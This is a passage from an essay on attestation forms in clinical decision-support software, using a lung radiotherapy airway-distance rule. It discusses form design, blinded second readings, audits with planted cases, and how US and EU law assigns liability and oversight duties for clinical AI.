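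This design comes closest to an attestation of all the remedies here that were tested in a randomised trial, because the clinician had to certify something to continue. Clinicians still reordered the drug after 83 of the 194 alerts, but the researchers did not count how many of the certifications were justified, so the figures do not show whether those patients needed the drug.

The block may also have worked because clinicians rarely saw it. About 4% of their 8,826 prescriptions for either drug triggered an alert, and Strom called this interaction one of "the very, very few" known to matter. TechTarget, reporting on a later review of hard stops, mentions a study that attributed clinicians' acceptance to the low number of such alerts. The reviewers concluded that hard stops can be valuable, but that hospitals need to test them with users and look for harm.

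In the warfarin trial, the inconvenience fell on clinicians who wanted to continue. An attestation form that blocks the order until someone answers instead inconveniences those who stop to measure, while those who answer yes without measuring get through quickly. A block encourages checking only if the doctor has to enter information that requires looking at the scan.

### Evidence beside the question and a measured answer

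Putting the evidence next to the question can encourage clinicians to look at it. A hospital in Maine did this with guideline text for meropenem, an antibiotic that hospitals try to hold in reserve. *Nudging Away from Alert Fatigue* (Ezran, Mercuro and colleagues, 2023) describes the hospital's order screen, which summarizes the accepted uses and has a button that the prescriber must press to attest. The hospital chose this over interruptive alerts and outright restrictions, which can disrupt work.

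The study looked at attestation in ordinary use. The researchers tracked the rate of meropenem orders before and after the change, without randomising anyone. A fall could mean that prescribers read the summary and reconsidered, or that some other change reduced the need for the drug. We can't tell from the order rate or the button how many attestations were true. The summary also shows only the rule, but for the lung criterion, a doctor would have to see the scan to learn that the answer is no.

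Requiring a number makes it harder for clinicians to respond without looking. *Implementing nudges to promote utilization of low tidal volume ventilation (INPUT)*, a trial protocol, compares this approach with a prefilled answer. Patients on a ventilator do better with small breaths, which doctors set in millilitres per kilogram of the body weight predicted from height and sex. One version of the order screen fills in 6 ml/kg automatically. Another leaves the box empty and requires a reason only if the clinician enters more than 6.5 ml/kg. For a patient with a predicted weight of 70 kg, the first version would fill in 420 ml, and the second would require a reason above 455 ml.

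The empty version resembles the better airway question from earlier, since the clinician supplies a number and the software compares it with the limit. Clinicians can choose a ventilator setting correctly by following the guideline, but a distance is a fact about the patient, so software that prefilled the recommended answer would be inventing evidence. Even an empty box favors distances of 2 cm or more if the form requires a reason only for shorter ones, because the doctor can avoid typing a reason by entering 2.1. Asking for the nearest airway in every case, whatever the distance, removes that incentive.

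A "cannot tell" option is still worth offering to a doctor who has only an old or blurred scan. But the pancreatic surgeons in Wittel and colleagues' study seldom used theirs, so a hospital should not expect it to identify most of the borderline tumours.

### Fewer questions and a separate second reading

Clinicians have more time for each question if they get fewer questions. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of anticoagulant alerts, which the developers limited to those that reflected a clear consensus. Prescribers changed the order after 83 of 243 alerts (34.2%), a high rate compared with what most of the override figures in the previous sections imply. The researchers attribute this to careful selection of alerts and testing with users, though the pilot could not separate the effects of the two.

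When a prescriber corrected an order because of an alert, the software kept only the final version, so nobody could see the mistake the alert had caught. The system had to be redesigned to store the original entry. A hospital that wants to learn from its attestation forms likewise needs to store the first measurement as well as the final one.

Software can also show prompts only for patients at higher risk. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* is the protocol for another trial, which uses machine learning to identify patients at elevated risk of an overdose. Clinicians treating these patients have to justify certain prescriptions, such as a first opioid or a dose above a set limit. This approach reduces the burden on clinicians safely only if the model misses few high-risk patients, because clinicians see no prompt for those it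 misses.

The second reader can also be a program. As with two doctors, this helps only if they tend to make mistakes on different patients, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues. Suppose a doctor and a program each measure 10,000 gaps without seeing the other's answer. The doctor puts 2% on the wrong side of the 2 cm limit, and the program 5%. The hospital then sends every disagreement to another doctor:

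| | Errors unrelated | Program also wrong on half of the doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's errors | 200 | 200 |
| Errors that both make | 10 | 100 |
| Disagreements to settle | 680 | 500 |

If the program's errors are unrelated to the doctor's, the comparison exposes 190 of the doctor's 200 mistakes. If the program tends to fail on the same hazy tumours as the doctor, the comparison exposes only 100. There are also fewer disagreements in the second case, so a hospital that judged the arrangement by how smoothly it ran would prefer the second case even though fewer mistakes are caught.

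The program must also produce its figure before it receives the doctor's. In a sample from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had received them first, but in only 3% when it had not. The researchers had told the AI to disregard the doctor's diagnoses. A language model that reads "1.8 cm" on the form and then returns 1.8 cm adds no evidence, although the log would show two readers in agreement.

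When the doctor's figure and the software's disagree, the scan should go automatically to a different doctor who sees neither figure. The heart-sound trial suggests that a doctor who sees a conflicting answer from the software may abandon her own correct answer, and the veterinary study suggests that she may also see less need to consult a colleague. Sending the scan automatically to someone who hasn't seen the figures avoids both problems.

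### Audits with known answers

A hospital can test whether any of these designs works by including cases to which it already knows the answer. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) argues that "a review step that nobody has tested is a signature". He recommends that organisations relying on human review plant known errors, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer.

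The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes audits of random samples as a way to supervise medical AI on the market. These audits show how often the software or the final answer is wrong in practice, but they usually include too few unmet cases to measure *f*, the chance of a yes when the criterion is unmet. Planted cases let a hospital measure *f* because it decides how many of them don't meet the criterion. The hospital needs both kinds of audit to estimate how many wrong approvals get through.

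The German surgeons planted errors in 120 checklists and corrected any that nobody challenged, so this can be done in live care. For attestation forms, archived scans under invented names are safer, because a wrong distance planted in a real patient's record could reach the treatment plan if the safeguard failed. Doctors may recognise these scans as tests and take more care than usual, which would make the audit underestimate *f*.

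Small samples also limit what an audit can show about individual doctors. If 12 doctors each receive five archived scans with tumours too close to the airways, and they pass 12 of the 60, the estimate of *f* is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%. That is enough to tell a working form from a useless one. A doctor who passes one of her five also has an estimated *f* of 20%, but the interval runs from about 1% to 72%, so it would be unfair to discipline her based on that estimate.

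### A redesigned airway question

A reasonable design for the lung radiotherapy rule would combine an empty box, a hidden second measurement and a regular audit. The case for it rests partly on trials of other tasks and partly on reasoning about what each answer can reveal.

Take a patient with a 3.2 cm tumour whose old report gives a distance of 2.6 cm. The process could run as follows:

1. The engine first checks the other criteria. If one of them is unmet, it asks nothing.
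2. The form opens the current scan beside an empty box and a diagram of the airways. It does not show the 2.6 cm.
3. The doctor enters the shortest distance and the nearest airway, or chooses "cannot tell" and gives a reason. She enters 1.8 cm.
4. A program that has not seen her answer measures the gap on the same scan. If the two figures fall on different sides of 2 cm, or hers lies between 1.7 and 2.3 cm, the scan goes to a second doctor who sees neither.
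5. The engine applies the limit to the agreed distance. If the readings leave the answer in doubt, the criterion stays undecided and the specialists' meeting decides.

Here the doctor's 1.8 cm goes to a second reading because it is close to the limit, whatever the program's result. On the prefilled form, the same doctor might have kept 2.6 cm or entered a figure in between. The old report can still be useful after the readings, since a gap that shrank by 8 mm suggests that either the tumour has grown or someone measured incorrectly.

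The hospital also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. It could borrow from the antibiotic trials and let planning begin, showing "No airway distance was given" to everyone who opens the plan, including the staff who would give the treatment. A hard stop would come only before the first dose, which leaves time to measure the distance without delaying preparation. The hospital would still need a quick way to reach someone who can lift the block, because the warfarin trial shows that even a well-chosen block can stop treatment for patients who need it.

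The second reading takes the most resources, so the audit should test whether it helps enough to justify them. The hospital could send the same archived scans through the form with and without that step and compare the values of *f*. It could also send each doctor her own measurements beside the reference ones, as the antibiotic researchers did with prescribing rates, since that was the only one of their three interventions whose effect lasted after it ended.

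The audit can also show when to stop asking. With the invented harms used earlier (100 for treating a tumour that is too close, 20 for denying treatment to a suitable patient and 1 for asking), asking does less harm than assuming the criterion is met, but only if *f* is below about 86%. A hospital should want a far lower figure, but if an audit finds that doctors pass nine in ten of the planted tumours, the form does more harm with the question than without it.

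## Who is responsible for a confirmed criterion

If an audit shows that doctors are confirming tumours as far enough from the airways when they are not, a hospital can blame the doctors or the form. Its records will support blaming the doctors, because the software lacks the data to check the distance and records a named doctor's yes instead. A medical board, a court or an insurer can then question that doctor, and the developer can answer a complaint by saying that its software never judged the distance.

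The doctor is answerable for the truth of what she signed. Whether she should also answer for the harm depends on how the wrong answer came about. Suppose a tumour 1.8 cm from a bronchus passes the 2 cm limit and the treatment injures the patient:

| How the tumour passed | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The doctor answered without opening the scan | The doctor |
| The link opened last year's scan under this year's date | The developer, or the hospital staff who set up the link |
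| The diagram left out the bronchi to the lobes | Whoever wrote the rule |
| The clinic allowed two minutes, and the form had no "cannot tell" option | The hospital |
| Two doctors measured carefully and both misjudged a hazy edge | Perhaps nobody |

In every case, the record shows a pass under a doctor's name.

### Whether the doctor should answer for the harm

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US doctors, holds the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI in a patient's care (*Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, 2024). It also expects a physician who follows an AI's recommendation to be able to give a reason. For the lung rule, the fact that the box already showed 2.6 cm would be a weak reason.

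There is a good case for holding the confirming doctor responsible. The doctor knows the patient, can open the scan and can refuse to go ahead. If one person is responsible, the patient doesn't have to work out which of several organisations made the mistake. Confirmation would also be worth less if nobody had to answer for it.

But making doctors responsible for an error doesn't always enable them to prevent it. A doctor could measure carefully and still get the wrong distance because the software had opened an old scan under a new date. Fear of blame can also push doctors towards the software's answer, as with the two radiologists in the aneurysm study who felt compelled to follow up marks they doubted. Because boards have power over doctors' licences but not over developers' code, their position works better as a rule for disciplining doctors than as a full account of who caused the harm.

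US law is broadly consistent with the boards' position. Medical Economics (2026) reports that AI vendors' contracts usually contain broad disclaimers, and that in most states the physician remains responsible for any recommendation that reaches patient care. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A doctor's attestation would be useful evidence for a developer making the same argument.

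According to Law360, a legal news service, the key issues in a malpractice case are whether the physician departed from the standard of care and whether that harmed the patient. Whether automation bias or something else caused the departure matters less. A signature alone therefore does not decide the case, and a doctor who trusted a persuasive prefilled figure may be in much the same legal position as one who never looked at it.

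The standard of care can also change. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that AI may come to affect what counts as reasonable practice. If most hospitals used a program to check airway distances, a doctor who ignored one might find that decision harder to justify. In a brief on state policy, the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, raises the question of liability for not using AI as well as for using it.

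Carelessly confirming a criterion can also cause legal trouble, even if the patient is not harmed. The US False Claims Act covers false claims for government money, and its definition of acting "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A doctor who attests to a distance for a Medicare patient without checking it cannot safely rely on the defense that she didn't know it was wrong.

### Dividing the duties

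The AMA wants to spread responsibility more widely, and its October 2026 framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when much of the AI's development and use is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's losses. Under such a clause, a hospital could end up paying for a lawsuit over the vendor's mistake.

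In November, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a product, the AMA wants that organisation to be held responsible for harmful errors. This extends an older AMA policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, that whoever mandates the use of AI should bear all the liability.

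The main argument for dividing the duties is that the people who can prevent an error should have a reason to do so. In one of the AMA's examples, software recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may be unable to check what information the software used, but the developer could have made the software display it.

One objection is that nobody may end up paying, because the doctor may blame the developer, the developer may blame the hospital's settings, and the hospital may blame the doctor. Bettelheim mentions that fault inside an opaque model is hard to prove, a difficulty that would fall on the injured patient. The AMA also has an interest in the outcome, since the people it wants to protect are its members. One way to meet the objection would be to let the patient claim the full amount from any party at fault and leave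 the parties to divide the bill among themselves.

The words "as intended" could also weaken the protection that the AMA is asking for. If a developer's instructions say that doctors must verify every prefilled answer, a doctor who accepts 2.6 cm without opening the scan has not used the product as intended and may lose the protection. That seems fair if she had time to look, but less fair if the hospital gave her two minutes.

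Critics of human review object that it is unfair to hold a clinician responsible for confirming something she had no time or means to check. Lack of means is the better excuse, because a clinician who can't see which scan the software used can't discover that it was the wrong one. A clinician who lacks only time can still decline to confirm a measurement she didn't make, if the form lets her. If the form accepts only yes or no and blocks treatment until she answers, the hospital shares responsibility for the resulting false answers.

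Planted cases can help a hospital tell a careless doctor from a bad form. Suppose 12 doctors each review 30 archived scans of tumours that are too close to the airways. If every doctor passes about 21, the form or the schedule is probably at fault, and disciplining the doctors would leave their replacements with the same problem. If 11 doctors pass about 3 each and one passes 21, the hospital should talk to that doctor. Thirty scans are enough to separate these results, since the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 83% for 21 passes and 3% to 26% for 3.

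### Five levels of autonomy

Responsibility also depends on what the software does after the doctor answers. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, Journal of Medical Internet Research, November 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for clinical AI. The examples in the table apply these levels to the lung rule.

| Level | Name | Example for the lung rule |
|---|---|---|
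| A0 | Informational support | The software displays the 2 cm limit and a diagram of the airways |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends radiotherapy, and the doctor writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order and holds it until a doctor authorises it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It sends the order for any patient within set limits, without asking about each one |
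| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the treatment over time and adapts the plan to new scans |

A level applies to one task and action in a particular workflow, so the same engine could be at A1 for a drug recommendation and at A2 for a radiotherapy order.

At A2, the software prepares an action that it could carry out, but a person must give explicit, informed and case-specific authorisation before the software releases it. For the lung rule, these three conditions could mean the following:

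- **Explicit**: the doctor has to do something to authorise the order. A prefilled yes that stands unless she changes it would not count.
- **Informed**: she sees the current scan, the measured distance and the other criteria, including any that the engine has assumed.
- **Case-specific**: she authorises one patient's order at a time, unlike the Cigna doctor who described signing denials in batches of 50.

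A doctor can meet the explicit and case-specific conditions by clicking once for each patient. Establishing whether she was informed is harder and would require a test with known answers.

Confirming a criterion is also different from authorising a treatment. Suppose the airway distance is the last undecided criterion, and the engine sends the radiotherapy order as soon as a radiologist enters 2.6 cm. No doctor has authorised the treatment for this patient, because the radiologist confirmed only the measurement. Under Liu and Liu's definitions, the system is closer to A3 than A2, even though the log contains a doctor's name. To stay at A2, it would have to show the finished order to the prescribing doctor and ask her separately to authorise it. The radiologist would then be responsible for the measurement, and the prescriber for the decision to treat.

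### Making the review effective

Liu and Liu propose controls to make human review effective, and to withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that support it fail. Such controls might include those in a related proposal, *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, where the amount of review depends on how severe and irreversible the harm could be, how urgent the decision is, how much uncertainty or conflict there is, and whether the task raises fairness concerns. The institution then decides who may act, who must supervise or attest, and when a second review is necessary. Another related proposal, *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, adds accountable reviewers and set response times.

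These ideas lead to fairly strict review for the lung rule. A dose of radiation is irreversible, so the review has to come before the first session. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues more generally that oversight is most meaningful before irreversible actions, and less so as a nominal final step. The hospital would name a reader for the second reading of a borderline distance and set a deadline, such as one working day. If the reader missed the deadline, the scan would go to someone else.

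Liu and Liu also propose an "autonomy safety case", a document that links the software's authority to evidence from where it is used and to the remaining risks. For the lung rule, the most relevant evidence would be *f*, the chance that a doctor says yes when the tumour is too close. To make audits affect the software as well as the doctors, a hospital could decide in advance that the software drops from A2 to A1 if an audit finds *f* above 20%. The software would still give advice but would no longer prepare orders.

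The scheme is still only a proposal. Liu and Liu's examples do not show that any system is reliable, and the paper calls for independent evaluation of whether people classify systems consistently, how much work the scheme creates and how it affects care. It also treats greater autonomy as optional. A1 might be enough for the lung clinic, since writing the order probably takes the doctor less time than measuring the gap.

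### What US and EU rules require

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* points out that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define what level of human review is still meaningful as software becomes more autonomous. The main US and EU rules also leave much of this undefined.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it require evidence that the human check works? |
|---|---|---|
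| FDA guidance on decision support | Current, but not binding | No, only that clinicians can review the basis for the advice |
| US certification of health record software | In force, with disclosure rules revised since 2025 | No, and clinicians do not have to review the disclosures |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not yet applicable to medical devices | Partly: oversight must be effective, but the article sets no required detection rate |

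US law exempts some decision support software from device regulation. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA's current guidance, issued in 2026, recommends that developers explain the software's purpose, inputs and logic in plain language and draw attention to missing data. A lung rule engine could easily do this by listing the three criteria with the value and source of each, and marking the distance as missing.

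This condition concerns what the software makes possible. A developer doesn't have to measure how often clinicians review the basis for a recommendation or how many errors they catch. An engine could still qualify even if doctors approved all its recommendations without reading them, provided that it displayed the right information and met the other conditions.

A program that measures the gap on the scan does not qualify for the exemption, because it analyses an image. The FDA can therefore require evidence. For some programs that mark suspected disease on scans, this has included studies of how well clinicians read scans with the software. The measuring program may therefore face more scrutiny than the form on which a doctor approves its result. The Minnesota Medical Association (2026) notes that no national policy guides the use of AI outside the device rules.

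The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Monitoring the software alone would not show how often doctors catch its mistakes, so a new framework would have to cover the doctor and the software together.

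US certification rules deal with disclosure. ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024) describes the version that took effect in January 2025, which required certified record software to provide fields for information on how a decision support tool was developed, tested and meant to be used. Rule-based tools had 13 fields, and predictive tools, including those based on machine learning, had 31. Some fields could contain "unknown", which ONC advised clinicians to treat as a sign of the tool's quality. Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

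Clinicians did not have to read this information, though ONC called doing so best practice, and each hospital decided which of its staff could see it. The software had to let clinicians give feedback on rule-based advice, but giving it was optional. A doctor could therefore find out who developed the lung rule without learning how often her colleagues wrongly confirmed its criteria. In December 2025, the government proposed dropping the disclosure fields as part of the HTI-5 rule. That rule is now final, so a newly certified product may not offer all of them.

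Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a check that works. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, and requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, and to interpret and override its output. Developers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. Under Article 26, hospitals that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

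A doctor's mere presence would therefore not satisfy the Act. But a developer could provide a warning about automation bias and a training course without showing that either improves the detection of errors. Wrong advice misled many of the physicians in the Pakistan trial despite their AI training. Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, where at least two people generally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for a tumour measurement.

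The Act originally applied these requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone this to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed removing medical devices from the products to which the requirements apply directly. Even if the article takes effect for devices, it probably would not cover the lung rule engine, which compares the distance with 2 cm, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The article would cover a program that estimates the distance with machine learning.

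EU product liability law may give developers a stronger reason to make the check work. New rules for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 treat software as a product. A patient injured by defective software can claim compensation from the developer without proving negligence. The developer cannot exclude this liability by contract, and a doctor's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient if a defect also contributed to the harm. A licence that left final decisions to doctors, like the one in the Alabama case, would therefore not by itself defeat such a claim, although the patient would still have to show that the software was defective.
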